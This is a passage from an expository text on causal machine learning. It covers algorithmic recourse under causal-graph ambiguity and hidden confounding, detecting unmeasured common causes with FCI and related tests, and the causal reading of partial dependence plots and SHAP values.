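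An analyst can't learn from one application per person how much of the noise is permanent. In the method for ordinary records, the analyst instead chooses a number τ for how closely people's ranks agree across the two attempts. Each person is ranked against others whose features have the same direct causes. The ranks are identical at τ = 1 and unrelated at τ = 0. Plečko and colleagues applied this method to a dataset of 10,459 applications for home equity credit. The action they considered raised the share of an applicant's accounts that had never been delinquent to 85% and lowered the credit balance to 20% of the limit. The predicted results varied more at smaller values of τ, so a promise of approval depends heavily on a number that the analyst has to assume.

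A lender can estimate τ if it records the same people before and after they follow its advice. It can also test whether the assumed form of the relationship between the two attempts is right. In a partly simulated dataset with 500 such people, the test reliably detected that the assumption was wrong when everybody's rank improved on the second attempt. Plečko and colleagues assume no hidden common causes. They mention that a hidden common cause could also make the test fail, so a failed test would be a useful warning but wouldn't identify the problem.

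### One action for several possible graphs

All these calculations start from a known causal graph, but ordinary data are usually consistent with several. These graphs, called an equivalence class, imply the same independences but differ in the direction of some arrows. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, look for actions that work under all or most of the graphs in the class.

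The first example is a mortgage applicant whose bank considers savings and debt. The data fit both a causal graph in which savings reduce debt and one in which debt prevents saving. The easiest action that succeeds under either graph fails under the other. A slightly harder action, setting both savings and debt, succeeds under both graphs because neither feature can then change in response to the other. This is the same solution as controlling both income and spending in the earlier loan example.

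Their two algorithms start by fitting a separate set of equations for each candidate graph with Gaussian processes, a flexible kind of regression that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. An action passes on a graph if the model's expected score after the action, minus two standard deviations, is at least 0.5.

- Worst-Case Recourse searches for the cheapest action that passes on every graph.
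- Graph-Weighted Recourse gives each graph a weight and searches for the cheapest action that passes on graphs with a chosen share of the total weight.

Both algorithms adjust an action in small steps to reduce the sum of the effort it requires and a penalty for failing, then check it on new simulated outcomes. In Worst-Case Recourse, the penalty depends mostly on the graph with the worst result, while Graph-Weighted Recourse uses a weighted average over the graphs.

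Requiring success on every graph can leave some people without any advice. Suppose the model uses only debt and the applicant can change only savings. If one candidate graph has an arrow from debt to savings, changing savings does not affect the decision under that graph, so no action succeeds on every graph. Li and colleagues prove this in general. In their example with 20 graphs and 100 people, Graph-Weighted Recourse found an action for all 100 people when the action had to succeed on 60% of the graphs, for 95 at 80%, and for 38 at 90%.

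Relaxing the requirement produces more advice, but the advice can be worse. The largest test used chains of 20 features, each with 20 candidate graphs of equal weight, and 1,000 simulated people with an unfavourable decision. Graph-Weighted Recourse needed to pass on 80% of the graphs:

| Out of 1,000 people | Worst-case | Graph-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Received a recommended action | 341 | 436 |
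| Action passed a second check on the fitted equations | 229 | 436 |
| Action changed the decision in the true model | 251 | 184 |

The relaxed algorithm gave advice to 95 more people but helped 67 fewer, and the number who received advice that didn't work rose from 90 to 252. It can ignore four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph may be one of them. Since it returns the smallest action that passes, it can also replace an action that works on every graph with a smaller one that fails on the true graph. The second check rejected none of the 436 actions because it used the same candidate graphs and fitted equations.

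In smaller problems the relaxation made less difference. With three features, the share of people who received advice rose from 91% to 93%, and the share of actions that worked fell from 99% to 95%. In a simulated loan problem with eight candidate graphs, the relaxation helped when applicants could not change their savings directly. Worst-Case Recourse found advice for only 19 of 1,000 people, while an algorithm whose advice had to pass on half the graphs found advice for 202, and more people succeeded. Whether relaxing is worthwhile therefore depends on which features people can change. A lender can't measure the true success rate without following up with the people it advised.

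Li and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes, and acknowledge that a hidden common cause could exclude the true graph from the candidates. In the income and spending example, the two candidates are an arrow from income to spending, which requires a raise of 1.0, and an arrow from spending to income, which requires a raise of 0.5. A raise of 1.0 therefore works on both. It would also be enough if a hidden cost of living explained the entire correlation. But if each unit of income raised spending by 0.8 and a hidden trait offset part of the correlation, the applicant would need a raise of 2.5, so an action that works on every candidate graph can still fail.

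### Recourse that allows for hidden common causes

von Kügelgen and colleagues drop the assumption. Instead of predicting one result, they calculate the lowest and highest expected scores that are compatible with the records. Their method requires the arrows between the features, but not the form of the equations, and any hidden common causes may be present. Every feature must have a limited number of possible values.

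One such feature can respond to another in only a limited number of ways. Suppose that income and spending are each low or high, and that income affects spending. There are four types of people: those who always spend little, those who always spend a lot, those who spend a lot only if their income is high, and those who spend a lot only if it is low. A hidden common cause can make some types more common among people with high incomes. The method treats the share of each combination of income and type as unknown. Among the shares that reproduce the recorded frequencies, it finds those that give the lowest and the highest expected score. If hidden causes may connect all the features, this is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers can solve exactly.

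An example with invented numbers shows how much the hidden cause matters. Suppose that 40% of people with high incomes and 20% of people with low incomes have high spending. The bank's model gives someone with a high income a score of 0.8 if their spending is low and 0.3 if it is high. The bank approves applicants who score above 0.5. An applicant with a low income and low spending wants to know whether a high income would lead to approval.

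This applicant either always spends little or would spend a lot with a high income. If there is no hidden common cause, the shares of the four types are the same at both income levels. The probability that the applicant would spend a lot after the raise is then between 25% and 50%, and the expected score is between 0.55 and 0.675, so the advice leads to approval on average. If there may be a hidden common cause, we cannot infer from people with high incomes how those with low incomes would respond. The probability can then be anything from 0 to 100%, and the expected score anything from 0.3 to 0.8.

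In this two-feature case, the bank can guarantee approval on average only if it would approve the applicant whatever happened to their spending. This condition is strict, but justified given how little the records show. The bounds can be narrower if experts know that hidden causes affect only some pairs of features. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give a version for that case, though the optimisation is harder.

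The number of response types grows quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no feature has 4 types with one yes-or-no cause, 16 with two, and more than 4 billion with five. The analyst must also divide continuous features such as income into categories or make additional assumptions about them. Even a lower bound above 0.5 guarantees approval only for the average person with the same features, although the method can bound the worst case instead.

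Later work on recourse has mostly gone in other directions. Plečko and colleagues and Li and colleagues both assume there are no hidden common causes. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) studies what happens when people follow a model's advice and so change the data it depends on. It assumes the structural causal model is given and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work.

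### Approval without improvement

The discussion so far has covered whether the advice changes the decision. Causal recourse accounts for the effects of features on each other, but it is still designed to change the model's output. If a proxy feature is easy to change, an algorithm that minimises effort will recommend changing it.

König and colleagues use the example of a hospital that admits visitors without a recent Covid test only if a model predicts that they are unlikely to be infected. The model uses symptoms, which are effects of infection. Cough drops reduce the symptoms, so they can get a visitor admitted without making the visitor less infectious. Vaccination, by contrast, lowers the risk of infection. Like symptoms, a proxy that shares a common cause with the outcome predicts the outcome without influencing it.

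Improvement-focused causal recourse changes the condition that the cheapest action has to meet. If Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as not being infected, the action a must satisfy

P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), features before the action) ≥ γ

where γ is a chosen probability such as 0.95. Changing a feature that has no effect on Y can't increase this probability, so the method recommends only causes of Y. It has two versions. One applies the three-step calculation to the individual and needs the full structural causal model. The other needs only the graph and the absence of hidden common causes, and estimates the average result among people who share the features that the action doesn't affect. If the hospital knows visitors' postcodes, for instance, it can estimate the effect of vaccination among people with the same postcode, but can't take the visitor's own symptoms into account.

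Someone who improves also needs the model to recognise it. König and colleagues prove that if there are no hidden common causes, the best ordinary predictor remains accurate after people change causes of the outcome. (It may not remain accurate after they change proxies, as when people dipped their fingers in dye.) A guarantee of improvement then also gives a guarantee of approval. Let t be the approval threshold and η the probability of approval. Scores are at most 1 for people whom the model approves and at most t for the rest, so the average score is at most η + (1 − η)t. If that average equals the probability of improvement, γ, then

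η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% of the people who follow the advice get approval.

König and colleagues compared nearest-change explanations, causal recourse and their own improvement-focused method on four simulated or partly simulated datasets, with ten runs of 200 people each. In three of the datasets, people could easily change features that did not affect the outcome. Nearest-change explanations and causal recourse both led to approval there, but almost nobody's actual outcome improved. In one of these three datasets, an employer predicted programming skill from people's education, experience and activity on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The two older methods recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding commits (recorded changes to code), while the improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience.

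In the fourth dataset, every feature was a cause of the outcome. Causal recourse did lead to improvement there, but for only about half the people, because it searched for actions that only just crossed a threshold of 0.5.

The improvement-focused actions took more effort, since earning a degree is harder than editing a profile, but they were more likely to still lead to approval after the model was replaced. When the researchers trained new models on the same data with similar accuracy, those models were unlikely to approve people who had followed the older methods' advice, while approval rates for people who had followed the improvement-focused advice hardly changed. Someone who spends months changing a proxy feature may find that the bank has updated its model in the meantime. The bank could promise to honour its original advice, but König and colleagues point out that this would commit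 it to decisions it knows are wrong.

The main objection is that this method leaves out easy and effective options. A refused applicant may need the loan now, and may reasonably prefer the easiest way to get it. König and colleagues accept that gaming a model may be justified if the model serves a morally questionable purpose. They also distinguish recourse from contesting a decision. If someone is refused entry to an event because a model relies on a spurious correlation between infection and country of origin, telling them to get vaccinated conceals the problem, whereas a counterfactual explanation that mentions the country gives them grounds for a complaint. Another approach is to make the model rely less on features that people can game, but this may reduce its accuracy because those features can be highly predictive.

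The experiments assumed correct causal knowledge, but a hidden common cause can make improvement-focused advice harmful. In the earlier example where stained fingers prompt doctors to treat patients sooner, staining has a real effect of −0.2 on lung damage but a fitted weight of +0.30. An analyst who correctly draws an arrow from staining to lung damage, but assumes that nothing hidden affects both, would advise patients to clean their fingers. For each unit of staining removed, predicted damage would fall by 0.30 while real damage would rise by 0.2.

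### How readers interpret counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation only describes the model, but readers may take it as a statement about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this in two online experiments with people in the UK and Ireland, reported in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*.

The 93 participants in the first experiment imagined that a friend, Tom, wanted a higher salary, and answered questions about nine features. Some plausibly affect salary, such as having an advanced degree. Others, such as renting a penthouse, are more likely to result from a high salary, and a few, such as owning an office plant, seem irrelevant. One group answered without hearing of any AI system. Another learned that an AI system had used the features to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third also read a counterfactual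 explanation for each feature, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

For each feature, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with it to earn more, which is a question of prediction, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary, which is a question of causation. Participants who read the explanations gave higher recommendation ratings than either of the other groups, but their expectation ratings were not significantly higher than those of participants who saw only the prediction. The explanations therefore seem to have changed beliefs about what would raise Tom's salary, not just about which features go with a high salary. Recommendations for getting a degree and for changing between the public and private sectors did not change significantly, probably because most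 people already believed that these affect salary.

The second experiment, with 271 participants, repeated the comparison with and without a warning. In the warning condition, people who read the explanations were told that AI systems learn correlations, that a feature correlated with higher salary doesn't necessarily cause it, and that the explanations describe only those correlations. The explanations again raised the recommendation ratings when there was no warning. Ratings were significantly lower with the warning, and no longer differed from those of people who had seen only the prediction.

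That is encouraging for such a simple remedy, but the prediction-only group is an imperfect standard because, in the second experiment, seeing the prediction without an explanation already raised recommendation ratings above those of people who had not heard of the AI system. The effect in the first experiment was also small, and participants were advising an imaginary friend, with nothing at stake for themselves, about a subject they knew something about. Tešić and Hahn expect explanations to have at least as much influence in less familiar domains, because recommendation ratings rose even for features that people thought had little to do with salary, such as smart watches and office plants.

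## Finding a hidden common cause in the data

Many methods for recourse and for causal Shapley values assume that the table includes every common cause. An analyst can't check this assumption using only the correlation between two columns, but additional columns sometimes make a check possible, because a real effect and a hidden common cause may imply different patterns of independence.

### Four columns and an unrecorded fifth

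Suppose that the hospital still doesn't record smoking, U, but does record how much each patient works with dyes (W), how stained their fingers are (X), how damaged their lungs are (Y) and how much dust they have breathed at work (Z). In reality,

X = U + W + e₁

Y = U + Z + e₂

where all the terms on the right are independent and have variance 1. The analyst doesn't know these equations and sees only the correlations. Dye work and staining have a correlation of 0.58, staining and lung damage 0.33, and lung damage and dust 0.58. Dye work is independent of lung damage, staining is independent of dust, and dye work is independent of dust.

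These facts are enough to infer a hidden common cause:

1. Suppose that staining affected lung damage. Since dye work and staining are correlated, one affects the other or they share a cause. The possible paths from dye work to lung damage are then W → X → Y, W ← X → Y, and W ← V → X → Y, where V is some other variable. None of them contains a collider, so dye work would be correlated with lung damage. It isn't, so staining does not affect lung damage.
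2. Suppose that lung damage affected staining. By the same argument, dust would be correlated with staining. It isn't, so lung damage does not affect staining.
3. Staining and lung damage are correlated although neither affects the other, so by Reichenbach's principle they have a common cause.
4. Dye work is not that cause, because it is independent of lung damage. Nor is dust, because it is independent of staining. The common cause is therefore not in the table.

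If staining caused lung damage, and their correlation were still 0.33, the correlation between dye work and lung damage would be about 0.19 instead of zero. The inference depends on the difference between 0.19 and zero.

It also assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the causal graph implies it, and not because two effects happen to cancel. Another assumption is that the columns don't affect which rows are included in the data. If the hospital admitted only people with stained fingers or damaged lungs, for example, admission would be a collider, and stained fingers and lung damage could be correlated among patients without any common cause.

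### The FCI algorithm

Fast causal inference (FCI) applies this kind of reasoning to any number of columns. Peter Spirtes and colleagues developed it in the 1990s. It takes a table, a statistical test of independence and a threshold for that test. The user can also supply background knowledge, such as the fact that lung damage does not stain fingers.

The algorithm first links every pair of columns. It then tests whether each pair is independent, first in the full data, then with one other column held fixed, then with two, and so on. When it finds a set of columns that makes a pair independent, it deletes the link and stores the set. In the example, it deletes the links between dye work and lung damage, staining and dust, and dye work and dust, which leaves dye work – staining – lung damage – dust.

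Next, FCI adds arrowheads. An arrowhead at a variable means that this variable does not affect the one at the other end of the link. FCI looks for three columns A – B – C in which A and C have no link. If B were the middle of a chain or a fork, A and C would become independent only with B held fixed. So if the stored set for A and C does not include B, then B is a collider, and FCI puts an arrowhead at B on both links. Dye work and lung damage are independent without holding staining fixed, so staining gets two arrowheads. Lung damage gets two for the same reason, and the result is

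W o→ X ↔ Y ←o Z

The link between staining and lung damage now has an arrowhead at each end. PC, a related algorithm that assumes there are no hidden common causes, would run into a contradiction here because it would have to draw separate arrows in both directions.

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, summarise how to read such graphs:

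| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A affects B, directly or through other variables |
| A ↔ B | neither affects the other, and they share a hidden common cause |
| A o→ B | B does not affect A; either A affects B, or they share a hidden common cause, or both |
| A o–o B | the data leave both ends open |
| no link | A and B are independent once some set of recorded columns is held fixed |

Independence tests can at best identify an equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same independences, including graphs with hidden variables. FCI therefore outputs a partial ancestral graph, which shows what all the graphs in the class have in common and has a circle wherever they differ.

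FCI can sometimes confirm a real effect. Suppose smoking and air pollution are independent, both increase the tar in people's lungs, and tar damages the lungs. If all four are columns, FCI draws an arrowhead into tar from both smoking and pollution, because tar is a collider between them. Smoking and lung damage become independent once tar is held fixed, so tar is not a collider between smoking and damage. Its link to lung damage must therefore be a plain arrow, tar → damage. The same test rules out a hidden common cause of tar and lung damage, because such a cause would make smoking and lung damage dependent when tar is held fixed.

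### What FCI returns for the smoking example

In the original smoking example, the table contains only staining, lighters and lung damage. Each pair has a correlation of 1/2, which falls to 1/3 when the third column is held fixed but never to zero. FCI therefore deletes no links and adds no arrowheads:

staining o–o lighters, staining o–o damage, lighters o–o damage

This output contains no causal information. Adding more proxies, such as ashtrays or the smell of a coat, wouldn't help, because they would also be correlated with everything else. This isn't a weakness of the algorithm, since the same table could come from a world in which staining and lighters do harm the lungs.

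The result changes if the hospital adds a column for hours spent at a dye works, which are correlated with staining but independent of lung damage. Staining then becomes a collider, and its link to lung damage gets an arrowhead at staining, which rules out an effect of staining on the lungs. If the analyst also specifies that lung damage doesn't stain fingers, the link becomes staining ↔ damage, and FCI has found the hidden common cause. The dye-works hours are the most useful column in the table for FCI, even though the prediction model gave them a misleading weight of −0.2. An analyst who suspects a hidden common cause should therefore look for columns that affect the feature in question and have no other connection to the outcome.

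### Cancellation, small samples and mixed causes

Faithfulness can fail when effects cancel. Suppose that stained fingers again lead doctors to treat patients earlier, so that each unit of staining lowers lung damage by 0.2, and that the fumes from each unit of dye work raise it by 0.2:

Y = U + 0.2W − 0.2X + Z + e₂

Dye work adds 0.2 to lung damage through the fumes and subtracts 0.2 through the stains, so it is statistically independent of lung damage. FCI returns the same graph as before, which wrongly shows that staining does not affect the lungs.

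In *We Are Not Your Real Parents*, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2019) call faithfulness a strong but generally reasonable assumption, since exact cancellation hardly ever occurs unless someone arranges it. But near-cancellation causes the same problem in a table of ordinary size. If the fumes added 0.15 instead of 0.2, the correlation between dye work and lung damage would be about −0.03, and the hospital would need more than 8,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting it.

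Errors are common in small samples even without cancellation. In the case where staining does cause lung damage, dye work and lung damage have a correlation of 0.19. With 100 patients, a standard test at the 5% level would miss it about half the time. When that happens, FCI would treat the two variables as independent, delete the link, and then report a hidden common cause that doesn't exist. One wrong deletion can also produce wrong arrowheads elsewhere in the graph, because later steps build on earlier ones.

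The most important limit applies to features that both affect the outcome and share a hidden cause with it. If we remove the fumes from the last equation, staining lowers lung damage by 0.2 while smoking raises both. Dye work is then correlated with lung damage through staining, and holding staining fixed doesn't remove the dependence, because staining is a collider between dye work and smoking. FCI keeps the link between dye work and lung damage and returns staining o→ damage. This is correct, since the mark is consistent with an effect, a hidden cause or both, but the analyst can't tell from it which applies. A two-headed arrow appears only if neither variable affects the other. Even a plain arrow does not in general rule out a hidden common cause alongside the effect.

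### Explaining predictions with variables that are not inputs

Janzing and colleagues argued that hidden common causes are no problem for explaining a model in terms of its own inputs, because the inputs are the only causes of the output. Sani and colleagues consider explanations in terms of other variables. For example, a neural network that reads chest X-rays takes pixels as input, but a doctor wants to know whether it responds to fluid around the lungs. Similarly, an auditor who has a bank's decisions but not its model can only relate the decisions to whatever columns they have collected.

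The explanation uses a list of features that someone chose, and the model may respond to a feature that is not on the list. If the missing feature also affects a listed one, confounding returns, because the missing feature is a hidden common cause of the listed feature and the prediction.

An algebraic example shows what this does to a Shapley value that adjusts correctly for every feature on the list. The prediction depends on three features of an image:

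Ŷ = μ₀Z₁Z₃ + μ₁Z₁ + μ₂Z₂

The analyst has columns for Z₁ and Z₂ but not for Z₃, which affects Z₁. Without that column, the calculation can't vary Z₃, which stays at its value z₃ in the image. The Shapley value for Z₁ comes out as

(z₁ − E[Z₁]) · (μ₀z₃ + μ₁)

This is zero whenever μ₀z₃ = −μ₁. For example, suppose μ₀ = 1, μ₁ = −1 and μ₂ = 1, all the features average zero, and Z₁ and Z₃ have a covariance of 0.5. For an image with z₁ = 2 and z₃ = 1, the analyst gets zero for Z₁. With all three columns, Z₁ contributes −2.5 if it comes before Z₃ and 0 if it comes after, so its correct Shapley value is −1.25.

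The zero has some meaning, because changing Z₁ in this image would not change the prediction. But it is wrong as a Shapley value, and an analyst would be mistaken to conclude from it that the model ignores Z₁. The value is generally wrong for other images too, although it is exactly zero only by coincidence.

Sani and colleagues instead propose putting the listed features and the model's predictions in a table and running FCI on it. The only background knowledge they add is that a prediction can't affect the content of an image. A feature with a plain arrow into the prediction is a cause of it, one with a circle is a possible cause, and one with a two-headed arrow is only associated with it.

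### Bars, circles and triangles

The final version of Sani and colleagues' paper, published in 2025, includes a simulation in which they knew what the model used. They generated black-and-white images that could contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, a circle and a triangle. Each image had a yes-or-no label that made both kinds of bar more likely. Vertical bars also made horizontal bars more likely, and horizontal bars and circles made triangles more likely.

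A neural network detected the shapes, and a logistic regression used them to predict the label. The regression gave horizontal bars a weight of 1.56 and vertical bars 1.28, but circles only 0.09 and triangles 0.07. With an intercept of −1.83, the model predicts "yes" only when both bars are present, and a circle or triangle never changes the prediction. The predictions were correct for 78% of 20,000 images.

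Triangles are still a good clue to the prediction. According to the simulation's equations, they appear in about 62% of the images with a "yes" prediction and 21% of the others. The researchers then left horizontal bars out of the list of features, which made the bars a hidden common cause of triangles and the prediction.

FCI correctly returned triangle ↔ prediction. It could do so because of the circles, which play the same role as dye work in the hospital example. Circles are correlated with triangles but have practically no connection to the prediction, so triangles are a collider and cannot affect the prediction. FCI marked vertical bars as a possible cause. They do affect the prediction, but they are also correlated with the missing horizontal bars through the label, so FCI could not exclude a hidden common cause.

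This is a clear success, but the conditions were favourable. The dataset had thousands of images and only three listed features, and one of those features, circles, happened to be exactly the kind needed. If the researchers had left out circles as well, they could not have learned from the table that triangles have no effect.

### Seven findings in chest X-rays

For the test on real medical data, Sani and colleagues chose 240 chest X-rays from a public collection of 108,948. A radiologist had marked 120 of them as showing pneumonia, and the reports for the other 120 contained no findings. They excluded one X-ray because of missing information. The table had a yes-or-no column for each of seven findings from the radiology reports, such as an enlarged heart or a nodule, and a column for the predictions of a neural network that was about 75% accurate.

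Sani and colleagues drew 100 random resamples of this table, ran FCI on each and counted how often it identified each finding as a cause or possible cause of the prediction. It consistently identified infiltration (a hazy or dense area in the lung), atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and effusion (fluid around the lung), but not masses or nodules. They find this reassuring because the three identified findings are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

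The evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody knows which findings the network used, so there is no right answer to compare with. All the resamples come from the same 239 X-rays, so agreement among them shows that the result is stable, not that it is correct. In addition, none of the comparison images had any findings, so every X-ray with a finding came from the pneumonia group. This selection creates correlations among the findings, and between the findings and the prediction, that might not exist among ordinary patients.

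The links for the three findings also varied between resamples, appearing sometimes as a plain arrow and sometimes as an arrow with a circle. The researchers point out that an auditor can use FCI to examine a model from its predictions alone. They add that the answers may be weak if the data can't exclude hidden causes anywhere, in which case more background knowledge is needed.

A second experiment, on a classifier of bird photographs, suggests that the results also depend on the settings. With a test threshold of 0.05, the most stable possible causes among 26 features were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. In a later version of the paper, which used a threshold of 0.00001, they were size, eye colour and bill shape. A stricter threshold makes it harder to reject independence, so FCI deletes more links.

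### The direction of the regression weights

When no columns are independent, as in the original smoking example, some researchers look for other traces of a hidden cause. In linear models with variables that are not normally distributed, one trace is that the error left over from a regression is typically uncorrelated with the features but not independent of them. For normally distributed data, the averages, variances and covariances contain all the information, and any set of these is compatible with a model that has no hidden common cause. Researchers can then only test whether that model would require a strange coincidence.

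*Detecting confounding in multivariate linear models via spectral analysis* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017) presents a test for a hidden common cause. It is based on the idea that the features' effects on the outcome should be unrelated to the correlations among the features. The test splits the features' variation into principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the features, ordered by variance. Without a hidden cause, the regression weights should be spread about evenly over the components. A hidden cause usually concentrates them on the components with the largest or smallest variance.

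In the smoking example, the two principal components are the sum of staining and lighters and the difference between them. The fitted weights are both 1/3, so they lie entirely along the sum. This could easily happen by chance with only two features. If there were nine proxies, each with a weight of 0.1, the weights would still lie along just one of nine components, which would be very unlikely if the true effects were random. But true effects need not be random, and if every proxy really did the same harm, the weights would look exactly the same and the test would wrongly indicate a hidden cause.

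The method estimates the strength of confounding as

β = |error|² / (|true weights|² + |error|²)

where the error is the part of the fitted weights that comes from the hidden cause, and the bars stand for the length of a vector. A value of 0 means no confounding, and 1 means that the true weights are all zero. Since neither part is visible separately, the algorithm computes what the spread over the components would look like for many values of β and picks the one that matches the data best. *Confounder Detection in High Dimensional Linear Models using First Moments* (2018) proposes a variant that compares only an average of the spread instead of its whole shape.

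To test the method against a known answer, Janzing and Schölkopf built an apparatus in which a laptop screen showed a nine-pixel webcam image and a sensor measured the screen's light. Two small lamps with the same random brightness, one shining on the webcam and one on the sensor, served as the common cause. With randomly chosen images and no lamps, the estimated strength was correctly 0. When only its lamp's light reached the sensor, the true strength was almost 1 and the estimate was 0.68.

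Estimates were also too low in setups that combined a real effect with a common cause. The researchers attribute this to neighbouring pixels, which tend to be bright together and each add to the light, so the true effects were not random relative to the correlations. The same is likely in many ordinary tables, where features are positively correlated and all push the outcome in the same direction.

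They also applied the method to ratings of red wine, with 11 ingredients as features. The estimated strength was 0 with all 11. It rose to 0.55 when they dropped alcohol, which had by far the largest weight, and stayed at 0 when they dropped any other ingredient instead. This check is appealing because the hidden variable was known, but it would be more convincing if they had not rescaled the features first, which they say lacks theoretical justification and recommend avoiding.

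The estimate is a single number for all the features, so a low value doesn't show that any particular feature's weight is right. In data on 77 areas of Chicago, a regression suggested that having more people without a high school diploma reduces violent crime. Janzing and Schölkopf think this is probably due to confounding, but their estimate for the table was only 0.07. The method also needs a lot of data. For tables with under 1,000 rows, they advise using it only with about ten features or fewer.

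### Choosing the shorter description

Kaltenpoth and Vreeken compare two explanations of a whole table, one in which the features cause the outcome and one in which a hidden variable causes all the columns. They can't choose between these by fit alone, because some hidden variable will always fit. For example, if the hidden variable were a copy of the features, the features and the outcome would be independent once it was held fixed. They therefore have to penalize complexity as well.

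The CoCA method (short for "confounded or causal") measures how many bits it takes to describe the data under each explanation. It assumes linear relationships and normally distributed noise in both, averages over the possible weights, and chooses the explanation with the shorter description. Its confidence measure is the difference between the two lengths divided by the larger one.

In simulations with three hidden variables, CoCA was highly accurate with six or nine features but much less accurate with one or three, because so few features contain too little information about the hidden variables. On simulated gene networks, whose relationships are far from linear, it did better than chance on the 75% of pairs for which its confidence was highest.

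The test on real pairs of variables is less informative. Kaltenpoth and Vreeken used 47 pairs from a standard collection, and themselves judged 41 to be mainly causal and 6 mainly confounded. Always answering "causal" would have been right for 87% of the pairs, and CoCA was biased towards that answer. It did rank the truly causal pairs higher in confidence, but six confounded pairs are too few to show how well it detects hidden causes.

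CoCA also classifies an association as either entirely causal or entirely confounded. On data from the webcam apparatus, it was confident and correct when one of these was true, and very uncertain when the strength of confounding was around 0.5. That uncertainty is appropriate, but most features in real tables probably fall between the two extremes. And since CoCA uses only the recorded columns, it would give the same result whether smoking does the damage or staining and lighters do.

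### Comparing several hospitals

Data from several places can reveal a hidden cause that data from one place can't. Suppose many hospitals record finger staining and lung damage, and average smoking differs between them. At a hospital where patients' average staining is 0, a patient with a staining of 1 has an expected lung damage of 0.5. At a hospital where the average is 2, a patient with the same staining has an expected damage of 1.5, because patients there are more likely to be heavy smokers. If staining itself caused the damage and nothing was hidden, patients with the same staining would have the same expected damage whatever their hospital's average.

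*Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) turns this into a general test. For two patients from the same hospital, the test checks whether one patient's treatment helps to predict the other's outcome, given the other's treatment and the recorded common causes for both. Karlsson and Krijthe prove that, under their assumptions, it does if and only if the treatment and the outcome share a hidden common cause. The treatment can be any feature whose effect is in question, as long as the outcome doesn't affect it.

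Unlike the tests based on regression weights or description length, this one does not require linear relationships. It also allows the effect of the treatment to differ between hospitals. A simpler check that compares separate estimates from each hospital could mistake such differences for evidence of a hidden cause. In simulations, and in partly simulated data based on records of twins, the test gave the right answer in most cases, particularly when the hidden cause produced a large bias.

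Karlsson and Krijthe write that nobody can check for hidden confounders in a single dataset. This is true in their setting, where every other recorded column affects both the treatment and the outcome, so none of them can be used the way dye work is used in the four-column example. With data from several hospitals, the differences between hospitals can be used in a similar way.

The key assumption is that those differences are independent of each other. The hospitals have to vary, but how common stained fingers are at a hospital must be unrelated to how its patients' lungs respond to a given amount of staining or smoking. This could easily be false. Hospitals in poor industrial districts may have more patients with stained fingers and also fewer lung specialists. Other patients' fingers would then help to predict a patient's lung damage even if no hidden variable distinguished the patients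 within each hospital. The test would report a hidden common cause, but one that differs between hospitals rather than between patients in the same hospital.

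## Adjusting for common causes that were measured

If a common cause is a column in the table, an analyst can adjust for it and, in principle, remove the confounding. A trained model doesn't do this automatically. The data from Zapata Gonzalez's simulated factory included batch size, but the models still relied on the number of workers. The analyst has to choose which columns to adjust for, then estimate the effect with a method that isn't affected by the model's shortcuts.

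### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. The software sets that feature to the same value in every row, leaves the other columns as they are, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. If X_C stands for all the other columns, the height of the curve at x is

E[f(x, X_C)]

The statistician Jerome Friedman proposed partial dependence plots in 2001 to help interpret complicated models. Zhao and Hastie (2019) point out in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that his formula is also the back-door adjustment formula, with the model's prediction in place of the true average outcome and all the other columns as the adjustment set. The curve therefore shows the real effect of setting the feature if the model predicts well enough and the other columns satisfy the back-door criterion, though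 you can't tell from the plot whether they do.

Zhao and Hastie tried this on house-price data from 506 areas of Boston. To read the plot for air pollution causally, they assumed that pollution affects none of the other columns, such as crime and the number of rooms, and that those columns block all the back-door paths. The plots from three kinds of model suggested that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution causes the drop or whether it is due to a common cause missing from the table.

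If a feature affects other columns, holding those columns fixed removes part of its effect. In the same data, houses further from the city's employment centres cost more on average, but with everything else held fixed, the model's predicted prices fall with distance, at least close to the centre. Location probably affects other columns, such as crime, and the model's curve leaves out those indirect effects. It estimates the direct effect, which is how much more buyers would pay to be nearer the centre if the areas were otherwise alike. The raw trend is closer to the total effect. To include the indirect effects, *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) adds a structural causal model of the features, so that changing one feature also changes the columns it affects before the model makes its prediction.

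Adjustment can also shrink an apparent effect without removing it. In data on 39,797 online news articles, those with emotionally extreme titles got up to 30% more shares, but the difference was no more than 10% in the partial dependence plot. Zhao and Hastie treat such results as hypotheses to test in a better-designed study.

### Ten thousand simulated customers

Even when the table has the right columns, a partial dependence plot or a SHAP value depends on how the model divided the credit among them. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulated software company in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. The article is part of SHAP's documentation, and one of its authors, Scott Lundberg, co-created SHAP.

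The simulation generates 10,000 customers whose subscriptions are up for renewal. The table has eight features, but it omits how much each customer needs the product and how many bugs they have run into. The causal graph works as follows:

- Customers who need the product more use it more and are more likely to renew.
- Sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who seem to need the product less.
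- Heavier users run into more bugs, and customers who need the product more report a larger share of them.
- Advertising spend on a customer depends only on their usage and on how recent the last upgrade was.
- Sales calls slightly increase product need and lead to other interactions with the customer.

Dillon and colleagues trained a gradient-boosted tree model to predict renewal and explained it with SHAP. The three most important features were the discount, advertising spend and the number of bugs reported. None of them does much in the simulation:

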